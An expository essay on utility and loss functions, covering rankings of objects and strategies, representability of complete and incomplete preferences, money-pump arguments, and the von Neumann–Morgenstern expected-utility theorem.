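# Utility and loss functions as ways of ranking objects, strategies and outcomes

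## Objects, outcomes, strategies and the ranking that a function gives them

A utility function assigns a real number to each thing being ranked, with higher numbers for better things. A loss function assigns lower numbers to better things. Economists use utility functions to model what people choose, and statisticians use loss functions to compare methods of estimating an unknown quantity. Game theorists call utilities payoffs. In all these fields, the numbers are used primarily to rank things. These may be simple objects, such as flats or meals, or strategies, which are rules that specify what to do for each possible observation. It is much less obvious how to rank strategies than simple objects.

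### From numbers to a ranking

Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares only about the rent and the journey to work. She starts each flat at 2,000 points, then subtracts the monthly rent in euros and 10 points for every minute of the journey. Flat A costs 900 and is 40 minutes away, so it scores 2,000 − 900 − 400 = 700. Flat B costs 1,100 and is 20 minutes away, so it also scores 700. Flat C costs 1,200 and is 25 minutes away, so it scores 550. A and B tie, and both rank above C.

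In general, write u(x) for the score of x. The function u induces a ranking by the rule that x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). If the two scores are equal, x and y tie. The ranking then has two properties simply because the real numbers have them:

- For any x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), so any two things can be compared.
- If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z), so the ranking is transitive.

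A complete ranking is a transitive ordering in which any two things can be compared, with ties allowed. Someone who finds A and B equally good has ranked them as tied, which is different from being unable to say how they compare. A single score cannot represent that inability. The next section discusses whether every complete ranking comes from some function.

The numbers a utility function assigns need not mean anything beyond the order. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes an agent, Jill, who lists the available foods on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She can number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers, and any such numbering is a utility function for her list. Utility in this sense is a position on the list, not pleasure or usefulness, and Jill does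 not seek it or save it up. The flat-hunter's points do have a further meaning, since each is worth a euro of rent, but the ranking of the flats does not depend on it.

She could equally well have used a loss. Adding the rent to 10 euros for each minute gives 1,300 for A, 1,300 for B and 1,450 for C. Lower numbers are now better, so the order is the same as before. The simplest way to turn a utility into a loss is to negate it, and adding the same constant to every score (here 2,000) does not change the order. The constant matters only for convention. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Loss function* requires a loss to be non-negative, in line with its interpretation as a cost, but negating A's utility gives minus 700. If the utilities have an upper limit, adding a large enough constant always makes every loss non-negative.

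### An umbrella, a forecast and four strategies

A flat is the same whatever happens tomorrow, but the results of many choices depend partly on facts that the chooser does not know. Suppose a woman has just heard the weather forecast and is about to leave home. The day will be rainy or dry. These are the two *states*, which are facts about the world that affect the result and that the chooser may not know. Her two *actions* are taking an umbrella and leaving it behind. The state and the action together determine the *outcome*, or final result. Suppose she assigns a loss of 3 to arriving dry after carrying an umbrella, 10 to arriving soaked, and 0 to arriving dry with her hands free.

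| | Rainy day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 3 |
| Leave it | 10 | 0 |

The table has four cells but only three outcomes, because she minds carrying the umbrella equally in either weather. Someone who felt foolish carrying one in sunshine would need a fourth outcome with its own loss. So how detailed the description of an outcome should be depends on what the ranking takes into account. Hausman adopts the economist Kenneth Arrow's demand that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman has no preference between coffee and beer in general, for example, but he does have one at seven in the morning with cereal, or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

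Describing outcomes in too much detail can make the theory empty, because even circular preferences then fit it. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No scores can match these preferences, since x would have to score higher than y, y higher than z, and z higher than x. But if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes, the circle disappears even though Jack's choices are the same. Hausman's remedy comes from the philosopher John Broome, who would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out such redescriptions but requires a view about which preferences are rational, and that view can't be derived from the scores.

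A *strategy* is a rule that says what to do for each thing that one might observe. Statisticians call it a decision rule or decision function. With two possible forecasts and two actions, the woman has four strategies:

| Strategy | If the forecast is rain | If the forecast is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take | take | take |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take |
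| Always leave | leave | leave |

Each strategy is an entire row. If a neighbour sees her set out with an umbrella after a forecast of rain, that action fits both "always take" and "follow the forecast". The two strategies differ only in what she would do after the other forecast.

The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. In *Elementary Decision Theory*, Chernoff and Moses (1959) consider an electrical contractor who can install wire of three thicknesses and who first asks the future occupants how much current they use. A strategy assigns one of the three thicknesses to each of four possible answers, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 strategies. These include senseless ones, such as installing the thickest wire for families who report low use and the thinnest for those who report the highest.

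The state may not be directly observable. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) describes an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods in which an unknown proportion p is defective. The inspector prefers to accept the batch if p is below some threshold and to reject it otherwise, but testing every unit would cost too much. The state is p, the observation is the result of testing a sample, and a strategy specifies whether to accept or reject the batch for each possible result.

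### Expected value, and two fields with opposite signs

When the state is unknown but each possible state has a probability, an action is usually summarized by its expected value, which is the sum of its possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the woman has heard no forecast and gives rain a probability of 0.4. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Taking it is better, with an expected loss of 3, because the loss is 3 in either weather. At a probability of 0.3 the two actions would tie, and below that leaving the umbrella would have the lower expected loss. The expected loss of 4 is an average, since on any given day leaving the umbrella results in a loss of either 10 or 0.

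The calculation is older than the idea of utility. Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that in 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand and keeps the shillings in it. Huygens averaged the two sums of money and valued the game at ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings.

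In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, objected to valuing a gamble by its average payout in money. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He therefore averaged the utility of the gains instead. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. By this measure, if two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on an even bet, both are worse off, because each now holds a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats. (Gabriel Cramer had proposed the square root of money for a similar purpose in a letter ten years earlier.)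 Economists took up Bernoulli's theory in the 1870s, along with his convention of giving better outcomes higher numbers.

The same arithmetic entered statistics through astronomy, where one value had to be estimated from many imperfect observations. In *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities*, Laplace proposed treating every error, too high or too low, as "a real loss" in a game, weighting it by its probability, and choosing the method of combining observations that minimizes the average error. For a large number of observations, this led him to the method of least squares. In 1823, Carl Friedrich Gauss gave the method a new justification, which also rested on a measure of loss, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. *Decision functions*, a textbook chapter on the theory that grew out of this work, quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1887 credited both men with seeking the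 value that one "may most advantageously" assign, rather than the value most likely to be right.

Utility and loss probably have opposite signs because of their different subjects, gambling and measurement. There is almost no upper limit to what a gambler can win, so it is natural to count gains. But a measurement can't be better than exactly right, so an exact measurement scores zero and any error counts as a loss.

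The two lines met in the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald introduced a "weight function" in a 1939 paper to represent the relative importance of different errors, often measured in money, and this later became the loss function. Giocoli credits William Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student", with having the idea first. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A central case in their theory is the two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gains are the other's losses, so a single table of numbers describes both. Wald saw that a statistical problem has the same form, with the statistician as the player who bears the losses and "Nature", a stand-in for whatever fixes the state, as the opponent. Whether such a table shows utilities or losses depends only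 on which player's side it is written from.

Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician at the time, did not welcome the change. Giocoli quotes him insisting in 1955 that inductive inference uses no cost functions for faulty judgements. His objection is reasonable for research whose later uses nobody can foresee. It is much weaker for Wald's inspector, who has to accept or reject the batch today and for whom the two possible mistakes cost different amounts.

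### Describing, prescribing and scoring

People put these functions to three different uses, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A utility function can describe an agent's preferences. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the function represents those preferences if it assigns one thing a greater number than another exactly when the agent prefers it, and an equal number exactly when the agent is indifferent. On this reading, utility does not by itself explain a choice. Jill takes a banana rather than an apple because she prefers bananas, and on Hausman's account it would be a mistake to add that the banana attracted her by having more utility. Some philosophers go further and take the utilities in an expected-utility calculation to represent the strength of a person's desires, which Moscati considers debatable. Choices also don't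 always reveal preferences, since a person who prefers x to y may still choose y because she wrongly believes that x is not on offer.

The same function can *prescribe* a choice. In Moscati's example, a lottery ticket costs five euros and has one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. For the buyer, the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing the five euros a utility of −7. The expected utility of buying is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If not buying has a utility of 0, he ought not to buy. If he agrees with all this but buys the ticket anyway, the theory has failed to describe his behaviour, though its advice may still be good.

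The numbers in a prescriptive utility or loss function usually come from the person who bears the result. In an example from Chernoff and Moses, a contractor assigns a loss of 5 to wiring a house too thinly for a family with medium needs, which covers the cost of redoing the job and the damage to his reputation. A competitor might assign it a loss of 6. Wald also held that neither mathematics nor statistics could determine the shape of his weight function.

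Finally, someone can use a function to *score* a system from outside, as Laplace did when he compared ways of combining observations. A formula for averaging telescope readings has no preferences, and the loss that Laplace attached to its errors was a loss to the astronomer. Likewise, a taxi firm may grade its drivers by the number of trips they complete, and the top driver may care mostly about avoiding accidents. His score shows that he does well by the firm's standard, but the firm would need other evidence to learn what he prefers, such as what he does when he has to choose between speed and safety.

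### One score or several

In each of these uses a flat has one number, but a strategy has a score for each circumstance. Always taking the umbrella has a loss of 3 whether or not it rains. Always leaving it has a loss of 10 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry one. The first strategy is better if it rains and the second is better if it does not, so the loss function does not settle which strategy ranks higher, even though it ranks all three outcomes. Following the forecast does not even have a fixed loss within a single state, because forecasts are sometimes wrong. On a rainy day its loss is 3 after a correct forecast and 10 after a mistaken one, so its score for that state has to be an average, which statisticians call its risk. We therefore still need to define what "the best strategy" means.

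## Which rankings can be written as a function

A single utility function can represent any complete ranking of finitely many things, but not every complete ranking of infinitely many things. A utility function always produces a complete ranking, so a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared needs several functions.

### Counting what each thing beats

The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y, and x ≻ y means that x is strictly better, so x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not. For a finite set, let u(x) be the number of elements strictly worse than x. In the earlier example, flats A and B tie and both are better than C, so u(A) = u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

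These scores reproduce any complete ranking, because:

- If x ≽ y, then x beats everything that y beats, since the ranking is transitive. So u(x) ≥ u(y).
- If x ≽ y fails, then y ≻ x, since the ranking is complete. So y beats everything that x beats and also beats x itself, which makes u(y) at least u(x) + 1.

Counting how many things each one beats no longer works in an infinite set, because one thing may beat infinitely many others. But if the things can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, we can give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, and let u(x) be the total weight of the things that x beats. The weights add up to 1, so every score is finite, and the same two steps prove that the scores match the ranking. Mathematicians call a set *countable* if its members fit on a list, even an endless one. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but Georg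 Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers are not.

### A complete ranking that has no function

Olympic medal tables usually rank countries by gold medals and use silver medals only to break ties. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. Scoring a country with g golds and s silvers as g + s/(s + 1) gives the same ranking. The fraction is always below 1, so no number of silvers makes up for one gold.

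The formula works because different gold counts are at least 1 apart. Suppose instead that both quantities can be any real number, and that (a, b) beats (c, d) if a > c, or if a = c and b > d. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no function represents it. Suppose, for contradiction, that some function u did.

1. For every real number a, the pair (a, 1) beats (a, 0). So u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and there is a gap on the number line between the two scores.
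2. If b is greater than a, then (b, 0) beats (a, 1). So the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a rational number, that is, a fraction. Choose one from each.
4. Every real number a now has a rational number of its own. But the rationals are countable and the reals are not, so there are too few rationals to go round.

The proof uses only two values of the second coordinate, 0 and 1, so even a yes-or-no tie-breaker is enough to rule out a utility function when the first coordinate varies continuously.

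The economist Gérard Debreu found the condition that separates the two cases. A complete ranking of a set X comes from a function exactly when X has a countable subset D that is dense in the order:

whenever x ≻ y, there is some d in D with x ≽ d ≽ y.

Suppose there is a list of markers such that, whenever one thing beats another, at least one marker lies between them or ties with one of them. Then the weights can be used again. Each thing earns a marker's weight once if it ties with the marker and twice if it beats the marker. If x ≻ y, then x earns more than y from that marker and at least as much from every other. Conversely, any ranking that comes from a function has such a list, essentially because the rationals are such a list for the number line. The lexicographic ranking has none, since it would need a separate marker between (a, 1) and (a, 0) for every real number a.

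Economists more often use a version that Debreu published in 1954, which applies to bundles of goods and requires the ranking to be continuous. This means that small enough changes to two bundles never reverse a strict preference between them. The lexicographic ranking also violates this condition. It places (5, 1) above (5, 0), but lowering the first number in (5, 1) even slightly, say to 4.999, reverses the order.

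This exception rarely matters in practice. Anyone who measures both quantities to a fixed number of decimal places has only countably many pairs to rank, so a function exists. Incomplete rankings are a much more common problem and can arise with just two flats.

### Gaps, and sets of functions

The mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Suppose the flat-hunter is no longer sure that a minute of travel is worth 10 euros to her. She knows only that it is worth between 5 and 15. At those two rates, the three flats have these losses:

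| | Loss at 5 euros a minute | Loss at 15 euros a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A (900 euros, 40 minutes) | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Flat B (1,100 euros, 20 minutes) | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Flat C (1,200 euros, 25 minutes) | 1,325 | 1,575 |

A and B both beat C at either rate. But A beats B at 5 euros and loses to B at 15, so she can't rank A against B. She has a partial ranking, which is a transitive ordering with at least one *gap*, or pair she can't rank.

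A gap differs from a tie, which would break in favour of A if the landlord took 20 euros off A's rent. With that discount, B would still win at 15 euros a minute, so the gap would remain. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses this small-improvement test to tell gaps from ties. The test isn't conclusive by itself, because someone who ties B with A at both rents would give the same answers. That person's ranking would be complete, but its ties would not be transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions allow such a test to reveal incompleteness.

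A single function cannot represent a gap in her preferences, because it makes every pair comparable. Scoring each flat by the number of options it beats gives 2 for A at the reduced rent, 1 for B and for A at the old rent, and 0 for C. These scores agree with every preference she has, but they also rank the cheaper A above B, a preference she does not have.

A set of functions can represent the gap correctly. For a set U of functions, the rule is:

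x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The flat-hunter's set contains one function for each rate from 5 to 15 euros. The functions for 5 and 15 euros are enough to compare two flats, because a flat that scores higher at both rates also scores higher at every rate in between.

Every partial ranking can be represented by a set of functions, with x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set scores x at least as high as y. For each thing z, take the function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x ≽ y, then x is at least as good as any z that y is at least as good as, so every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1. If x ≽ y fails, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0. This works for the lexicographic ranking, which no single function can represent. However, the set can be very large. For rankings of actions with uncertain results, *An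 Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) obtains a family of utility functions that is in general uncountable.

Such a set of functions can be understood in two ways. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses someone who is unwilling to judge either a career in law or a career as a clarinettist at least as good as the other. This person may have no ranking of the two careers, or may have a complete ranking but it is indeterminate which one. In the second case, each function in the set is a candidate for representing that ranking.

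Either way, the flat-hunter still has to choose a flat. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure that explains much of how people choose in such cases. They discard any option that is worse than another, which here removes C, and then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion or at random. Someone who sees only the final choice may mistake it for a preference. The paper also criticizes the common practice in statistics and machine learning of forcing people to choose between options that they cannot compare.

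### A scale built from the ranking itself

Someone usually has to decide which functions to include in a set of functions. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) avoids that decision by replacing the real numbers with an algebraic object built from the preferences.

The basic element is a swap, where [A] − [C] means giving up flat C and getting flat A. Swaps add up, so [A] − [C] plus [C] − [B] equals [A] − [B]. A swap is favourable if the new thing is at least as good as the old one. Aryal collects all favourable swaps, and all sums of them, into a "positive cone", and treats things that tie as equal. The result, which Aryal calls the *ledger group*, is a group, meaning a system in which one can add and subtract, and the cone gives its order. It preserves all the information in a partial ranking, because x ≽ y holds exactly when [x] − [y] lies in the cone. The flat-hunter ranks neither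 A nor B as at least as good as the other, so neither [A] − [B] nor [B] − [A] lies in the cone.

A real-valued utility function assigns a number to every swap, and the number is never negative for a favourable swap. Aryal proves that each scoring of the objects that respects the ranking corresponds to exactly one such assignment. The ranking therefore determines the family of utility functions, and for a finite set, x ≽ y holds exactly when every function in the family scores x at least as high as y.

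This also makes the family easier to compute with. Each known preference is a linear inequality, such as u(A) ≥ u(C) or u(B) ≥ u(C). To test whether these inequalities imply that A is at least as good as B, one looks for a solution with u(A) below u(B). Such a solution exists here, so the inequalities don't imply that A is at least as good as B. If the flat-hunter later decides that she prefers A to B, that adds an inequality and eliminates some of the functions.

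The construction can express the difference between two improvements, but it compares their sizes only where the ranking already forces an answer. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three swaps add up to zero, so A, B and C are tied in the group. Aryal mistakenly counts every weighted sum αx₁ + βx₂ with positive weights as compatible with the lexicographic ranking. Under such a sum, a large enough amount of the second good would make up for having less of the first, which a lexicographic ranking never allows.

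### The argument against cycles

Many writers hold that an agent has a practical reason to avoid cycles and gaps in its preferences. Arbital's *Utility function* states, citing "coherence theorems", that anyone whose behaviour fits no utility function must be using a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them states this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, gives conditions under which preferences fit expected utility and does not mention losses. The case for avoiding cycles and gaps therefore rests on *money-pump arguments*, which need further premises.

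The first money pump dates from 1955. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the preferred contract has more prestige and pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because it pays a lot more. Starting with A, she pays the dean $20 to change to C, $20 to change to B and $20 to change back to A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

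A candidate who knows what the dean is planning can avoid this by stopping at C. But *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a scheme that works even on someone who looks ahead. The candidate has A, and the dean first offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers to exchange A for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. This means that refusing to pay at the start would leave her with B. She prefers A minus $20 to B, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

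The argument that her preferences are irrational has these premises:

- She prefers A to B by some margin, so there is a price small enough that she would pay it to have A instead of B.
- She knows all the offers in advance, chooses rationally and trusts herself to go on doing so, at least until she makes an irrational choice.
- Only the options still open to her matter at each offer, whatever she has refused before. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
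- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free.
- If preferences would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
- The dean's sequence of offers is possible.

Most people never meet such a dean, but Gustafsson argues that whether a person is rational can't depend on luck. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. So his argument is a good reason to think that something is wrong with cyclic preferences, but it gives little reason to expect that real agents don't have them.

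One reply is that the candidate could resolve at the start to refuse every offer. She would then have to turn down C at the last offer even though she prefers it to A, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference. If her resolution changed what she preferred, it would protect her from the dean only because her preferences would no longer be cyclic.

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not establish transitivity. Suppose someone is indifferent between coffee with one lump of sugar and with two, and between two lumps and three, because she can't taste the difference, but she prefers three to one. Her strict preferences form no cycle, but no function can represent her ranking, because her indifference would require all three cups to have the same score, while her preference would require three lumps to score higher than one. Gustafsson's further argument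 against such preferences relies on completeness.

### The argument against gaps

Suppose the flat-hunter already rents flat A for 900 euros a month. An agent offers to move her to B, and then offers her A again for 920. B still ranks above A at 920 if she values a minute at 15 euros, and below it if she values a minute at 5, so neither move goes against her preferences. If she makes both, she pays 20 euros a month more for the flat she started with. But her preferences don't require her to make either move, and Gustafsson accepts that this makes the scheme weak.

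His stronger scheme has up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the scheme. The agent offers A for 920, then A for 940, then B for 1,100, then B for 1,120. If she refuses them all, she keeps A for 900. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution, under which she should not refuse an offer if doing so could lead, through later choices that are not irrational, to something worse than the offer but not to anything better.

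Again she reasons backwards. At the last offer she might choose either A for 900 or B for 1,120, since she can't compare them. Refusing B for 1,100 could therefore leave her paying more for B and could not get her anything she prefers, so she should accept it. The second offer is then a choice between A for 940 and B for 1,100, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer, A for 920, could leave her with A for 940, so she should accept it. This time the principle requires her to pay extra for her own flat.

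Thornley replies that an agent with gaps can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the flat-hunter will not take B for 1,120 after refusing it for 1,100, or A for 940 after refusing it for 920. So she can refuse all four offers and keep A for 900.

The policy also never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose it did. She would have turned down some option X, and the policy would now forbid Y, which is worse than X, and leave her with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. But she would have foreseen that refusing X could lead only to something worse, so she would not have refused it. The policy can, however, make the candidate with cyclic preferences act against a preference. After refusing B, she could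 not take C, which is worse than B, and would have to keep A even though she prefers C.

Gustafsson had considered a similar approach, in which agents follow a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He concedes that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it. But he rejects the requirement because it violates Decision-Tree Separability. By the time of the last offer, B for 1,100 is no longer available, and he sees no reason why having refused it should count against choosing B for 1,120.

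Thornley seems to have the stronger argument here. When neither option is better, the flat-hunter has to choose somehow, and remembering what she has refused is at least as sensible as tossing a coin. If she knows that she will not take B for 1,120, it is odd to demand that she pay 20 euros a month as a precaution, even if she does not think taking B would be irrational. Thornley's question also differs from Gustafsson's. Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, and a policy that prevents losses without making the agent give anything up removes one reason to expect that they will.

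*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) cites tests by Tak and colleagues in which current language models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include completeness and transitivity. Models that reasoned more before answering complied substantially better. This suggests that models' preferences fit the axioms better as the models become more capable, though it does not show that money pumps are the cause.

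In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell make a different case against gaps in a ranking. Two people, John and David, share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John therefore vetoes changing from mushroom to anchovy, David vetoes changing from anchovy to pepperoni, and they can get stuck with mushroom. If each agrees to give up his veto with a suitable probability, they will have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. This agreement fills the gaps in their joint ranking, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with such gaps has an incentive to fill them in the same way.

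But the agreement improves on the veto rule, which an agent with gaps doesn't have to use. Under Thornley's policy, the pair could accept anchovy, which is not jointly worse than mushroom, and then go on to pepperoni. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proves more generally that an agent with gaps avoids foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty, if it picks a plan that is acceptable now and that no other currently acceptable plan beat earlier.

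Petersen also examines whether following this rule gradually fills the gaps. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. He proves that, for agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, no gaps close unless new options appear, and some always remain.

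Gaps in a ranking cause a problem when the options are gambles. Suppose the flat-hunter could toss a coin between A and B, or take flat D, which costs 1,010 euros and is 30 minutes away. The coin toss has an average loss of 1,150 at 5 euros a minute and 1,450 at 15. D has losses of 1,160 and 1,460, so every function in her set favours the coin toss. But A beats D only at the lower rate, and B beats D only at the higher one. She would therefore prefer the coin toss to D without preferring either A or B to D.

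This violates a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that if one gamble is better than another, at least one of its results must be better than some result of the other. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this principle and Independence, the axiom that a preference between two gambles survives when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The paper accepts incomplete preferences and gives up Independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) instead uses Negative Dominance, together with a principle about personal good, to argue against incompleteness. It acknowledges a strong consideration on the other side, which is that, under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of outcomes with infinitely many people or moments must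 either be incomplete or have no finite description.

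## When the order is enough and when the sizes of the numbers matter

The flat-hunter needs only the order of the scores to choose a single flat. She also needs their sizes if she is choosing between one flat and a coin toss over two others, because she has to compare the first flat's score with the average of the other two, and the result depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a man can have 49 euros for certain, or toss a fair coin for 100 euros or nothing. Each option is a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. (The first has only one outcome.) He might score an amount of money by the amount itself or by its square root:

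| | 49 for certain | Even chance of 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x | 49 | 50 |
| u(x) = √x | 7 | 5 |

Taking the square root is an *increasing transformation*, a change of the numbers that keeps their order. Both functions rank 100 above 49 and 49 above 0, and they agree on every choice between guaranteed amounts, but they rank the two lotteries in opposite orders.

A *positive linear transformation*, which multiplies every number by the same positive constant and adds another constant, can't do this. The average of 3u + 7 is always three times the average of u, plus 7. So if the man scores money as 3x + 7, his options score 154 and 157, and the coin toss still ranks higher.

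Utility is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers means anything, and *cardinal* if the relative sizes of the gaps between them do too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares cardinal utility to temperature. It means nothing to call a 20-degree day twice as warm as a 10-degree day in Celsius, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

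Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that the sizes of differences in utility have no meaning. They thought that choices were the only evidence of utility, and that choosing tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals only an order. If they were right, it would make no sense to advise anyone to maximize expected utility, because x and √x put outcomes in the same order but can favor different lotteries. Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by using choices between lotteries, which reveal more than choices between certainties. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea, and he and Morgenstern published a simpler version in their 1944 book.

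### Measuring utility with lotteries

Their method starts by taking any two outcomes, say no money and 100 euros, and assigning utility 0 to the worse and 1 to the better. To find the utility of 49 euros, they look for the probability p at which the man is indifferent between 49 euros for certain and a lottery that pays 100 euros with probability p and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of 49 euros is also p.

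A man who averages square roots will be indifferent at p = 0.7, and a man who averages the money itself will be indifferent at p = 0.49. Both rank guaranteed amounts in the same order, but the different sizes of their numbers now correspond to different choices.

The same method works for outcomes outside the original range. If a chance p of 400 euros is as good as 100 euros for certain, then p × u(400) = 1, so u(400) = 1/p. If a chance p of 100 euros, with a fine otherwise, is as good as nothing happening, then the utility of the fine is −p/(1 − p).

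All this assumes that the man ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which he might not. He might refuse to be indifferent at any value of p. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions on preferences under which the method works. They apply to outcomes, lotteries, and compound lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which money-pump arguments try to defend. The other three are:

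- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse than B.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a chance p of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance p of B, with C otherwise.
- **Reduction.** Two lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have.

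Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that every chance of it, however small, is unacceptable. If someone prefers 101 euros to 100, and 100 euros to death, continuity implies that she would accept some tiny risk of death for the extra euro. People take this kind of risk when they cross a road to pick up a coin.

The proof is short when there is a best outcome and a worst one:

1. By continuity and the other axioms, every outcome x is as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Call the chance of the best outcome in that lottery u(x).
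2. By independence, putting that lottery in place of x inside a larger lottery leaves the larger one exactly as good as it was.
3. After replacing every outcome in this way, only the best and worst outcomes remain. By reduction, all that matters is the total chance of the best one. If the original lottery gave x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, this chance is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is its expected utility.
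4. By independence again, a higher chance of the best outcome is better. So the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.

This also shows how much freedom remains in the numbers. Suppose another function v ranks all lotteries correctly by its own averages. Since x is as good as a chance u(x) of the best outcome and 1 − u(x) of the worst, v(x) must equal u(x) × v(best) + (1 − u(x)) × v(worst). Rearranged, this is

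v(x) = [v(best) − v(worst)] × u(x) + v(worst),

a positive constant times u(x), plus another constant. The person's preferences therefore fix the utilities up to a positive linear transformation. The unit and the zero are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and everything else is fact.

### From obeying the axioms to maximizing expected utility

Many philosophers have taken the theorem as an argument for the rule of conduct that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. They reason that rational preferences satisfy the axioms and so match the expected values of some utility function, which they take to be the agent's true utility function.

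Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject the step about the true utility function. They discuss theorems that derive degrees of belief as well as utilities from preferences, but the problem is the same. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. Likewise, a theorem that people can be represented as maximizing expected utility does not show that they do.

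In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, so his preferences satisfy the axioms. Then a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in peril and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers, and chooses, the action that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy every axiom, and the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, but he no longer maximizes expected utility given his actual beliefs and desires. So even a perfect argument that people ought to obey the axioms would not show that they ought to maximize expected utility given what they believe and want.

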